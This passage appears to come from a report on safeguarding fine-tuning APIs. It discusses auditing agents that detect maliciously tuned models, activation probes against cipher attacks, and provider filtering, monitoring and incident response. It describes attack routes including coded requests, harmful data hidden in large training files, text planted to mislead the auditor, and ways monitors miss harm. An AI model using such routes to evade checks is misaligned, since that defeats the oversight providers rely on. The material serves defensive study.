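With all its tools, the agent caught the largest number of malicious models at a 1% false-alarm rate, but very few when no false alarms were allowed. Part of the reason is that a better-equipped agent finds real weaknesses in harmless models. For example, the model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A provider looking for accidental damage would want this model flagged, but a provider deciding whether to suspend a customer for malice would count the flag as an error. The two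 decisions need separate scores, or at least separate thresholds.

Combining several audits also helped. In one version, ten agents audited a model, and another agent reviewed their findings and investigated further. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question both models, this group caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

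The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. The researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%, and they weren't independent, because the researchers audited each of the five harmless models 20 times. They also set the alarm threshold using the same audits they report. Five harmless models can't represent the variety of data real customers upload.

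The agent did worst on a model that had picked up bad behaviour from number sequences written by a misaligned model, because nothing in the training file looked suspicious. It also struggled when a small amount of bad data was hidden in a large harmless file, until the researchers gave it the summary tool. An attacker might plant text in the training file to mislead the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

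The agent's own safety training can also keep it from checking for some risks. The researchers used Sonnet because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, made it refuse to engage with some material, including chemical and biological weapons. A provider that wants an agent to check for the most serious risks would need a version that can discuss them, with tight controls on who can use it.

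A basic audit takes several minutes and costs about $1, while the tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. That is cheap enough to run on every job, although the version with all the tools costs more. Given the detection rates above, a provider should use the agent to decide which models need closer testing, and shouldn't approve a model on a low score alone.

### Reading the model's internal activity

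An audit ends before the customer starts using the model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tests a monitor that works during use. It is aimed at customers who teach a model a private code so that neither the requests nor the answers look harmful to a filter. The model still has to decode a request to answer it, and that leaves traces in its internal activity.

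Their monitor is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the list of numbers h with which the model represents the last token of a request, at one layer of the model. Its score is typically

score = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The provider learns w and b from requests it has labelled as harmful or harmless, then flags any request that scores above a threshold. The extra computing is minimal because the model produces h anyway.

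The researchers trained probes on the internal activity of several tuned models. The probes detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, even for kinds of code left out of their training. They did better than both an unmodified leading model reading the same requests and the tuned model judging its own requests. Relying on the tuned model's judgment is risky because the attacker has trained it. The probes' success across separately tuned models suggests that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase what they detect.

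The researchers describe the false-alarm rate as "low to moderate", but even a low rate would produce many false alarms at the scale of commercial use. Microsoft reports that hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If an exchange uses 1,000 tokens, a trillion tokens is a billion exchanges, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag a million of them. A provider could use the score to trigger a slower, more careful check, but not to suspend customers.

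The evidence also covers only coded requests. The researchers didn't train the probes on attacks like Davies and colleagues', in which innocent-looking exchanges are harmful in combination, and they left that test for later. They also found that harmfulness shows up in at least 100 separate directions in the model's internal activity, so any single probe might miss harmful requests that register in other directions. An outside assessor can't check any of this on a closed model without the provider's help, because the API doesn't expose the internal activity.

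### Filters, reviewers and suspended accounts

Microsoft applies the same real-time filters to the prompts and answers of deployed base models and tuned models. According to Microsoft, the default settings also cover copyrighted material and prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions), but customers can configure the filters separately for each deployment.

Besides filtering content, Microsoft looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's requests. It considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to intend harm. An AI model reviews a sample of flagged exchanges, and authorised staff may look at cases it can't settle. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or terminate the customer's access if the abuse is severe or repeated.

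Microsoft treats repeated jailbreak attempts as one sign of intent. A customer whose tuned model no longer refuses doesn't need jailbreaks, so the monitor has to rely on the harmful content itself and may work less well than it does on the base model.

The monitoring described in OpenAI's *Safety checks* covers GPT-5 and later models, but the models that customers can tune on the self-service platform are all older. Classifiers sort requests to the covered models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs more checks, or permanently block an individual end user whom the customer has identified with a code. The guide also promises safety checks on "all fine-tuned models" and links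 to the 13-category test, which happens before use. OpenAI may well monitor older models in other ways, but the guide doesn't describe any such monitoring.

Google uses automated classifiers to detect abuse and may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers flag something suspicious. It also has filters against child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that work separately from the Gemini model and that customers can't switch off. Google describes these as protections for its AI services generally. Google says it has stricter rules for models it designates "Advanced AI", so an assessor should ask whether a tuned model keeps its base model's designation.

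Providers should treat tuned models at least as strictly as base models, since filters may be a tuned model's only safeguard. A provider could reasonably lock those filters at the default level until the customer shows a need to relax them.

### Customers whose conversations nobody stores

Some customers can't let a provider keep or read their conversations, for example because they contain medical records. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, under which it doesn't store their prompts and answers for human review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft may ask a customer to accept human review if it detects signs of severe or repeated abuse. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

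OpenAI offers a similar arrangement and zero data retention, both subject to its approval. OpenAI says customers who use either are responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. That is reasonable for a hospital with a compliance department, but it helps little if the customer is itself misusing the model or hasn't noticed that its fine-tuning damaged the model.

A hospital might ask for relaxed filters so that doctors can discuss overdoses, for modified monitoring to protect patients' privacy, and for tuning on its own notes. Each request is sensible, but together they could leave a model with weakened refusals, looser filters and no human reviewer. A provider should consider the requests together and test the tuned model more heavily if it grants all three. It can run these tests with its own prompts, so it doesn't need to see patient data.

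### Which records to keep

Because Microsoft logs only its verdict on each tuned model, it couldn't work out from the log which models had only just passed, or which would fail a stricter pass mark. A provider can keep much more without storing any of the customer's text:

| Record | What the provider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Base model, parent model and total training along the chain | Find every model descended from a bad one |
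| Fingerprint of the training file | Recognise the same file in another account |
| Test version, with prompts and failures in each category | Judge the model again if the pass marks change |
| Filter settings and monitoring exemptions | See which safeguards are still working |
| Alerts, the customer's explanation and the provider's response | Notice when problems recur |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from the file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody can practically reconstruct a large file from it. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a careful attacker can avoid a match, but keeping the record takes almost no resources.

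### When a model in use turns out to be harmful

If someone reports a harmful answer, the provider should first try to reproduce it on both the tuned model and the base model. If the base model behaves the same way, the fault may affect every customer. A few attempts can miss the behaviour. If the tuned model misbehaves on a prompt 5% of the time, the provider has to send that prompt 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

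The interim response depends on the possible harm. A model that helps with weapons should go offline immediately. A model that occasionally gives poor financial advice could stay available behind tighter filters, or the customer could go back to the base model. Switching models suddenly could break a product that people rely on, because the customer's software may depend on the tuned model's format.

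The provider then needs to find copies and other versions of the model. Microsoft's customers may have copied it to other subscriptions or tuned it further, so shutting down one deployment may leave the same weights running elsewhere. Versions saved earlier in the tuning job may be harmless, but the provider should test them before offering one as a replacement.

Microsoft's practice of emailing the customer and allowing time to respond suits accidental damage. A malicious customer could use that time to get as much as possible out of the model, and would keep the answers even after the provider withdrew it. When the evidence points to serious misuse, the provider should therefore suspend access before it sends the email. The provider may also have to report a serious incident under EU rules.

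### When to test again

A tuned model's weights don't change after training, so repeating a test adds little unless the prompts are new. After one clean test with 100 prompts, a second clean test with 100 different prompts lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 3.0% to 1.5%.

A customer who moves to a new base model needs a full set of tests. OpenAI advises customers who are switching to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, latency and cost. That advice doesn't mention safety, though the customer may have tuned the old model partly to make it refuse certain requests.

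Providers also need to retest tuned models when new threats emerge. After Betley's team reported emergent misalignment, for example, a provider would have needed to retest the models it had already approved. The same applies when researchers publish a new way to get around filters. At $1 each, basic audits of 100,000 tuned models would cost about $100,000, and the provider could start with the models in use.

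Changes the customer makes, such as a new system prompt, looser filters or access to new tools, can also expose behaviour that the first test didn't reach. A tuned model that Microsoft has taken down for lack of use can return months later with an old test result, so Microsoft should run its current test on the model before putting it back into use.
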